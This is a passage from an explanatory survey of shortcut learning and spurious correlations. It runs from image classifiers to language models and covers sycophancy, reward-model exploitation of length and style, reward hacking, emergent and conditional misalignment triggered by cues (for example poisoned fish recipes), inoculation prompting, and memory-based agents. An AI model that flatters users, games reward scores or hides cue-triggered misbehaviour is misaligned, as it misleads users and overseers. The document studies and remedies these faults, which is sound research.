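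2. Shrink the heatmaps and compare them. A common measure of similarity is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps written as lists of numbers and σ sets the scale. Heatmaps a distance σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and those 3σ apart have a similarity of 0.01. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
3. Turn the links into coordinates. With the similarities in a matrix S and each heatmap's total similarity on the diagonal of a matrix D, compute the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the smallest eigenvalues. Each heatmap becomes a point with a few coordinates, and weakly linked groups lie far apart.
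4. Group the points with a clustering algorithm, or plot them and outline the groups by hand.
5. Look at some images from each group and decide whether the model used a legitimate feature. Membership of a group can then serve as a cue label.

For the older classifier, the horse pictures fell into four groups. One contained horses with riders, one contained hurdles and other riding scenery, one contained source tags on portrait pictures, and one contained source tags on landscape pictures.

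The method also found a shortcut in the neural network. The researchers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut.

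ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to examine this way one by one. Anders and colleagues therefore scored each class by how clearly its heatmaps separate into groups, so that people could start with the most suspicious. They checked 103 classes by hand. A high score was a good sign of an artefact, but even some of the lowest-scoring classes had one.

The most distinct group is not always the artefact, either. Among 32 groups of "swimming trunks" pictures, the two most distinct showed ordinary trunks. The third showed men's upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but should not be used to identify them. The search narrows down which groups to inspect, but a person who knows the task still has to judge whether each one shows an artefact.

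### Proposing patterns in text and testing them

A program can check exactly whether a text contains a suspected pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to suggest the patterns. The model reads batches of training examples without their labels and writes each suggestion as short code that returns true or false, such as a test for "never" in the second sentence. Other steps repair faulty code and merge duplicates. *UNMASK* then runs the tests on the training examples and keeps the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

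A trained model may still not rely on such a pattern, so the program checks whether the model predicts the associated label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third language model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the edits significantly lower the trained model's probability for the associated label, the pattern counts as a shortcut. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

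Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. BERT used nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough pretraining, used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplied the odds of a particular label by about 10.

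The program found ten strongly predictive words in each of two sets of film reviews. Thirteen of the 20 occurred often enough for the editing test, and by that test BERT depended on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "brilliant" are part of what the task measures. But the edits preserved the sentiment, so other words in the review still expressed it. A model that used many sentiment words would barely react to losing one, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that ignored the word.

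The patterns can also supply cue labels. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, and models trained on it tend to treat mentions of some social groups as toxic. Without using the dataset's labels for eight such groups, the program found patterns that mention six of them. This table gives BERT's worst-group accuracy after Deep Feature Reweighting with different ways of finding the patterns:

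| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Single words that best predict the label | 64.8% |
| Single words that also pass the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| Language model's suggestions, untested | 65.1% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. However, the advantage of UNMASK's patterns depends on the remedy. With a method that trains a separate model on the shortcuts, the patterns gave 66.0%, while single words gave 69.3%.

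Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the program can find only patterns that code can express, which excludes most differences of topic or style. When patterns occur together, the program also removes them in a single edit, so it may overstate the effect of each.

### What happens when examples are scarce

Delzer and Bender tested five remedies under conditions common in medicine, where data are scarce and the validation images share the misleading correlation. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version of each, 98% of one class had the cue, as did 2% of the other, leaving two rare groups with eight training images and two validation images each. In the other version, half of one class had the cue, so there was only one rare group.

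Each task had a misleading cue: the background when judging the brightness of a small square, a watermark when detecting smiles, the person's sex when detecting blond hair, and each hospital's colouring when detecting cancer in tissue slides. The researchers also used a real dataset of 1,507 ovarian follicles, in which size is a misleading sign of maturity.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the missing exceptions to a spurious correlation. A diffusion model changes each image slightly until the network's prediction changes. A teacher who knows the task then decides whether the correct label has changed too. Suppose the edit makes the watermark on an unsmiling face bolder and the prediction switches to "smiling". The teacher still sees an unsmiling face, so the edited image joins the training set with its original label, as an example of the rare combination of a watermark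 and no smile. If the edit produces a real smile, the program discards the image.

Two of the other remedies use Class Artifact Compensation's idea of a direction inside the network that represents the cue. One erases the direction, and the other penalises the network for reacting to it. The table gives *average group accuracy*, the mean over the four combinations of label and cue, when the methods that need cue labels had the true ones:

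| Dataset (rare groups) | Uncorrected | CFKD | Direction penalised | Direction erased | Group optimisation | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (2) | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares (1) | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiles (2) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiles (1) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
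| Blond hair (2) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair (1) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue (2) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue (1) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. On the smile data with one rare group, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%. But on the tissue data with one rare group, it left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, partly because only a pathologist could judge whether an edited slide was realistic.

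Unlike the other methods, CFKD also had a teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. A human expert would have to judge four edits of each of 1,000 images. Those 4,000 judgements are four times as many as it would take to label every image for the watermark. But the expert would only need to recognise a smile and wouldn't have to know about the watermark.

The comparison probably understates how well the simpler methods can perform. Deep Feature Reweighting works best on images that the network has not seen, but here it reused training images. The network had usually memorised these, so there was little error left to correct. Deep Feature Reweighting did much better on follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

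### Replacing true labels with discovered ones

Delzer and Bender then repeated the tests with cue labels from SpRAy. They could not obtain usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond hair dataset. The labels for squares were almost perfect. For smiles with two rare groups, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group that actually had ten, and only six of the 30 had the right cue label.

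Results with discovered labels were usually worse. The score for penalising the direction fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on smiles and from 79.8% to 68.8% on follicles, where the uncorrected network scored 72.5%. Erasing the direction gave steadier results, scoring 64.6% on smiles and 78.3% on follicles.

Even these labels depended on knowing what to look for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers, who already knew the cue, outlined groups by hand on many different plots. A developer who didn't know it might have stopped at the wrong plot.

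Some of the apparent failures may have been discoveries of a second shortcut. In the tissue slides, SpRAy picked out a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and in the blond-hair pictures it often grouped faces by background colour. The researchers had no labels to check whether either was a shortcut.

### Why two exceptions are too few for tuning

Developers choose the settings for most remedies by comparing results on validation images. If a rare group has two validation images, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 percentage points.

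Suppose a network that still has the shortcut classifies 20% of rare images correctly. It has a 4% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 100 settings that each produce such a network, and the results are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one network gets both right. A network that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of missing at least one. In practice the results are related across settings, so the odds will differ, but trying more settings still makes a lucky perfect score more likely.

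Delzer and Bender found signs that validation scores can be a poor guide to choosing settings. On blond hair with one rare group, erasing the cue near the start of the network scored best on the validation images, but erasing it at a middle layer scored best on the test images. On follicles with discovered labels, validation scores barely predicted test scores. Group distributionally robust optimisation and Deep Feature Reweighting were less affected because they had fewer settings to choose.

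CFKD avoids cue labels here too. It measures how often the teacher agrees that an edit changed the correct answer. This agreement should become more common as the network stops reacting to the watermark.

### Changing the data, the model or both

Changing the model does not usually reduce what developers need to know about a cue. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared rebalancing with methods that split a network's internal representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for the cue. These methods penalise statistical dependence between the two parts during training. All the methods, including rebalancing, required a cue label for every training image.

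The tasks were to classify digits despite stroke thickness, detect fluid around the lungs despite the patient's sex, and detect drusen, deposits under the retina, despite an artificial image filter. Cue and label matched in 95% of the training images. The table gives the AUC on test images with the correlation reversed:

| Training | Digits | Fluid around the lungs | Drusen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
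| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation penalty | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information penalty and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Rebalancing, which here meant repeating the rare combinations, provided most of the benefit on X-rays. The best pairings of rebalancing with other methods added little there but helped more with drusen, where results for rebalancing alone varied widely between training runs.

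The distance correlation penalty barely helped on X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. This is probably because sex and disease were correlated in the original training set. Even perfect features for the two would then be dependent, so the penalty works against accurate prediction unless rebalancing removes the correlation.

Combining rebalancing with the distance correlation penalty also removed more of the cue from the network. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the diagnosis features with 67% accuracy. With both methods, accuracy fell to 54%, close to guessing. Training on the X-rays took three minutes with both methods, two with rebalancing alone and 52 with the mutual information penalty alone.

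### Which cues only outside data will reveal

Before deploying a model, developers can realistically find artefacts that people can see, text patterns that code can express, and cues that produce distinctive heatmaps. For speech, testing a classifier on the silent parts of recordings can expose differences in recording conditions.

Developers can also look for the confounder instead of the cue. Archives often record which hospital or device produced an image, and tabulating diagnoses by source may reveal a problem that nobody can see in the pixels. The medical-imaging benchmark cites a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive cases came from a single source. Models trained on it learned to use side markers, annotations and image borders. Balancing the diagnoses within each source would weaken all these cues without anyone having to identify them. Compton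 and colleagues balanced hospitals in this way without knowing what made each hospital's X-rays recognisable. But when a source has almost no negative cases, there is little to balance, and more negative cases need to be collected.

Diffuse traces of equipment that nobody recorded are much harder to find, and so is anything that never varies in the collection. If every image comes from one clinic's camera, neither a class ratio nor a cluster of heatmaps can show how the model will react to another camera. Pewton and colleagues, for example, discovered how badly their network handled dark corners only by testing it on images that had them. Data from another source can reveal such a problem if that source differs in the relevant way.

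## Do the remedies carry over to language models?

A large language model learns mostly through *pretraining*, in which it predicts the next word across a vast amount of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by *fine-tuning*, or further training on a much smaller, curated dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky were among those who hoped that large language models could learn a task from a few examples and so avoid the artefacts of large task datasets. But the data used to train assistants have artefacts too. For example, the user's stated opinion may usually match the right answer in a set of conversations, and raters may usually prefer the longer of two responses.

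The cue can also be a general attitude. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. The model's answers on unrelated political topics then moved to the right.

### Attaching a user's opinion at random

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues measured it in Google's PaLM models with 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the instruction-tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly every sum. When the prompt added that the user was a professor of mathematics who agreed with the sum, the models tended to accept it.

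The remedy was random insertion. The researchers took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned each into a true or false claim. They then added a user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. For a film review labelled as positive, this gives four equally likely cases:

| Claim | User's opinion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
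| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

The correct answer is "agree" half the time whatever the user's opinion, so the opinion does not help predict the answer. This balance is easier to achieve than with frames on skin images because every synthetic prompt contains an opinion, which leaves no naturally occurring opinions that could preserve the old correlation.

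The training data must also use claims that the model can already classify correctly as true or false. Otherwise the correct answers look random, and the model may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion. Wei and colleagues therefore tested each model on 100,000 claims with the opinions removed and dropped the claims it got wrong. Because this filter did not use the opinions, it did not upset their balance.

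After brief fine-tuning on the remaining prompts, mixed with ordinary instruction data, the models repeated users' views on questions without a correct answer 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also rejected almost all the false sums, even when the user agreed with them. The training data contained no arithmetic, so the models had learned more than a rule about film reviews. The smallest model instead began to accept every false sum. It had scored close to chance on claims shown without a user's opinion, so the filter could not identify which claims it could judge correctly.

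Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had learned to disagree with everything would have passed. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums, but found that the models, especially small ones, could not reliably recognise them as correct even without a user's opinion. The synthetic prompts also shared one template, and sycophancy fell less on questions with a different format. A template can limit what a model learns from inserted opinions, just as pasted frames can differ from natural ones.

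### Pairing responses across prompts

Many developers train assistants with a *reward model*, which scores responses. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better one. The assistant then learns to produce responses that score highly, so it will exploit any artefact that raises the score. For example, if the better response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can pick the better one 80% of the time by scoring longer responses higher.

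*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for robust reward model training, tackles this by pairing responses across prompts. Suppose one prompt asks how to boil an egg, and the rater preferred an answer in bold type to a plain one. The method also pairs the plain answer with a bold answer to a different question, and marks the plain one as the winner because it is relevant. If neither response is about eggs, the pair counts as a tie. The training data then includes comparisons that a bold answer loses or ties.

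For each original pair, the method borrows four responses from two other prompts. This adds eight comparisons in which the relevant response wins and six in which the responses tie. Suppose that 60% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones use bold type, independently of one another. When only one response in an original pair uses bold type, that response wins 86% of the time. Across the original and new comparisons, the equivalent figure is 53%, counting a tie as half a win.

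But the correlation among the original pairs does not change. A reward model could learn to check relevance first and then use bold type to choose between two relevant answers. The calculation shows only that the added comparisons weaken the overall correlation, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that they remove the influence of such artefacts.

In a more direct test, the researchers planted an artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses. They trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another with the new comparisons. They then added the phrase at random to new responses and had each model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with the new comparisons picked responses with the phrase less often.

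They also trained both kinds of reward model on about 700,000 ordinary pairs. To limit the cost, they kept only new comparisons that the ordinary model had judged poorly, for a total of 2.4 million training examples. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

| Type of prompt | Ordinary reward model | Robust reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
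| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The robust model did better on difficult chat but worse on reasoning, where Liu and colleagues suspect that style had mattered less. An assistant trained with the robust model wrote shorter responses, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. An earlier method that corrected only for length reached 48.3%, so developers who knew about that one artefact could already get most of this gain.

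*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found cross-prompt pairing effective. It also searched for responses that the reward model scored wrongly and added them to the training data. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and one that exploits a known weakness, and still found severe failures on some of the 13 types of weakness. HARVE's remedy edits the reward model's final layer rather than the training data.

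### Training a model to agree with itself

Unlike random insertion, *consistency training* does not need correct answers. It trains a model to respond similarly to related inputs, such as a prompt with and without an irrelevant cue. For example, the clean prompt might ask for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the other version adds that the user thinks it is 14. If the model answers 7 to the clean prompt, training pushes it to answer 7 to the other version as well.

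A variant matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers:

loss = (1/L) Σ mean squared difference(h_clean, h_cue)

L is the number of layers, and h_clean and h_cue are the activations in each layer for the two prompts. In both variants the clean version is the target, so the method relies on the model behaving well without the cue.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They fine-tuned open models to each have one of four faults, then applied consistency training. The faults were sycophancy, a shortcut in restaurant reviews, *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how the model's work is scored) and *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics.

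For the shortcut, they kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambience and negative reviews that did not. The model had to output a sentiment score, and learned to treat ambience as a sign of a good review. The researchers tested it on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs per method:

| Fault | Matching answers | Matching activations |
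|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Ambience shortcut | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training did not entrench the ambience shortcut. The two average effects were in opposite directions, and neither was statistically reliable. Africa and Mani also tried five broader kinds of consistency training, such as fine-tuning a model on its own most confident answers. The shortcut weakened in about half of all 173 runs with restaurant reviews, as would be expected by chance alone.

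The entrenchment appeared in sycophancy, which fell in only a quarter of 174 runs. Africa and Mani explain that these models were already so sycophantic that their answers to clean prompts often contained the fault, which training then copied. Earlier studies had found that consistency training reduced sycophancy, but they had started with models that usually answered clean prompts well. Among Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in those that had only been pretrained before the experiment, and hardly changed in those that had already been instruction-tuned.

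The large reductions in reward hacking also need caution, because a model that has lost most of its abilities may be worse at exploiting a scoring rule. After answer matching, the models averaged 25.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. After activation matching they averaged 28.2%, compared with about 52% for the five broader methods.

### Naming the flaw in the training prompt

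*Inoculation prompting* keeps the flawed examples but changes the instructions that come with them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then left it out when they used the model. If the prompt asks for code that passes the one test shown and fails on all other inputs, a response that hard-codes the answer to that test follows the instructions. Training then puts less pressure on the model to cheat by default.

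The researchers also tested inoculation prompts on restaurant reviews. In their training set, reviews that mentioned ambience always had a sentiment of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Tags listed the topics of each review, which made the shortcut easy to learn. One inoculation prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with and without such prompts and tested it on reviews with the correlation reversed.

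The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Precise descriptions worked better than vague ones, and prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambience did much worse, so the benefit came from naming the right cue, not just from changing the prompt between training and testing. Inoculation again beat the alternatives in a second experiment, where the cue was food and the prompts had no tags.

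The method needs no masks, edited examples or cue labels, but somebody has to know the cue and describe it well. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In the review experiment, that strength correlated at 0.90 with how well a prompt worked. The wording can also matter a great deal. In a test on sycophancy, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made that prompt much less effective.

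Some flaws are also hard to elicit with a prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts requesting bad medical advice and similar behaviour often failed to elicit it, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests.

### Faults that return with the cue

An inoculated model can still have the fault. When Wichers and colleagues told their inoculated review model to use the ambience shortcut, it did so more than a model trained without inoculation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models can misbehave without an explicit request. Their models behaved well on standard tests, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

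A likely reason is that the inoculation prompt is itself a cue. It accompanies every flawed example, and nothing in the training data shows which of its features matter, so a model may tie the fault to the prompt's general form instead of its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this explanation. Prompts were best at bringing back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to its state in training, and this closeness predicted the effect better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

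Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with diluting bad data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. Because the added safe recipes had no fish, they made fish a perfect cue for poison. Balancing the dataset would have required safe recipes with fish.

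Inoculating at a different stage of training does not stop cues in the prompt from raising misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an intermediate stage before fine-tuning and marked the bad examples with an invented word. Misalignment was 0.21 without a cue and 0.51 when the prompt contained the word. Ordinary words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised it, to 0.38 and 0.43.

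Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misalignment when the training responses came from the model itself or included written reasoning. They also note that inoculation often removes the misalignment from ordinary use and makes it rarer even when a cue is present. Inoculation therefore suits cues that users will seldom write, but offers little protection against cues that appear in everyday prompts.

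### Spurious correlations in an agent's memory

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by operating a program or acting in a simulated household. Many agents store notes on past tasks and retrieve them later. These notes can contain spurious correlations even if the training data did not, and nobody can balance them in advance because the agent writes them as it works.

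*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to heat food. The type of task is a confounder because it both causes the agent to retrieve old notes that mention a microwave and makes going to the microwave the right action. The agent may then go to the microwave whenever a note mentions one, whatever the current task. Storing the result as another note can reinforce the mistake.

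The researchers built tests around three sources of such correlations: a confounder that appears in the records, one that does not, and selective storage. Selective storage can link unrelated things. If an agent kept only successful attempts, for instance, and success required either a good plan or an easy room, then poor plans in its notes would always come with easy rooms. The table shows results for the language model Qwen3.6-27B on household tasks, with four memory systems. The last three columns give the share of tests in which the agent followed the spurious pattern:

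| Memory | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Recorded confounder | Unrecorded confounder | Selective storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate on ordinary tasks and much more likely to follow a spurious pattern. Some increase in reliance on spurious patterns was inevitable, because an agent without memory has no misleading notes to retrieve. The same matching process finds useful and misleading notes, so retrieving fewer notes would lose some of the accuracy gain.

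The proposed remedy, CAMEL, is a form of removal. Memory systems commonly represent each note as a list of numbers. CAMEL subtracts the average of the notes written in the same situation, leaving what is specific to the note. If the average so far is (5, 2) and a new note is (5, 3), the system stores (0, 1). When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL also lowers the rank of any note whose position depends on features that mainly distinguish one situation from another.

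With AriGraph and a different language model, Llama 4, CAMEL raised accuracy on household tasks from 71.6% to 83.2%. Reliance on unrecorded confounders fell from 61.8% but was still 42.5%. CAMEL also leaves the links between notes in a graph unchanged, and attackers could exploit this by imitating genuine chains of notes.

### Which cues can be inserted into text

Random insertion works for language models when a developer can add the cue to a prompt or response without changing the right answer. Stock opening phrases meet this condition, and so do users' opinions about arithmetic problems. But many statements about users should affect the answer. If developers added "I am a vegetarian" at random to requests for recipes and kept the original responses, they would teach the model to ignore its users' needs.

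Changing a response's length is harder than inserting an opening phrase. Padding can make the response worse, and cutting can remove something important, so the original preference label may no longer be correct. Cross-prompt pairing avoids this by leaving each response intact and comparing it with a response to a different prompt. This works only when relevance to the prompt is enough to determine which response is better.

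A political slant or a persona is harder still, because it runs through the whole text. Developers could rewrite every example in several voices, but they would first have to notice the slant. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead change the training updates. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the strongest direction of change in its parameters. It then starts again from the original model and removes that direction from every update. They argue that a spurious factor shared by all the examples will dominate this direction, while a varied task will spread over many others.

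In experiments, GRASP more than halved the political drift and improved the financial advice. It also removed all the measured misalignment from a model trained to write insecure code. That model still performed 98% as well on the coding task as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. GRASP keeps what the model already knew about politics or personas, which the model may need for other tasks. But if the task produces the strongest change, GRASP will suppress the task, so someone still has to judge whether the direction is spurious.
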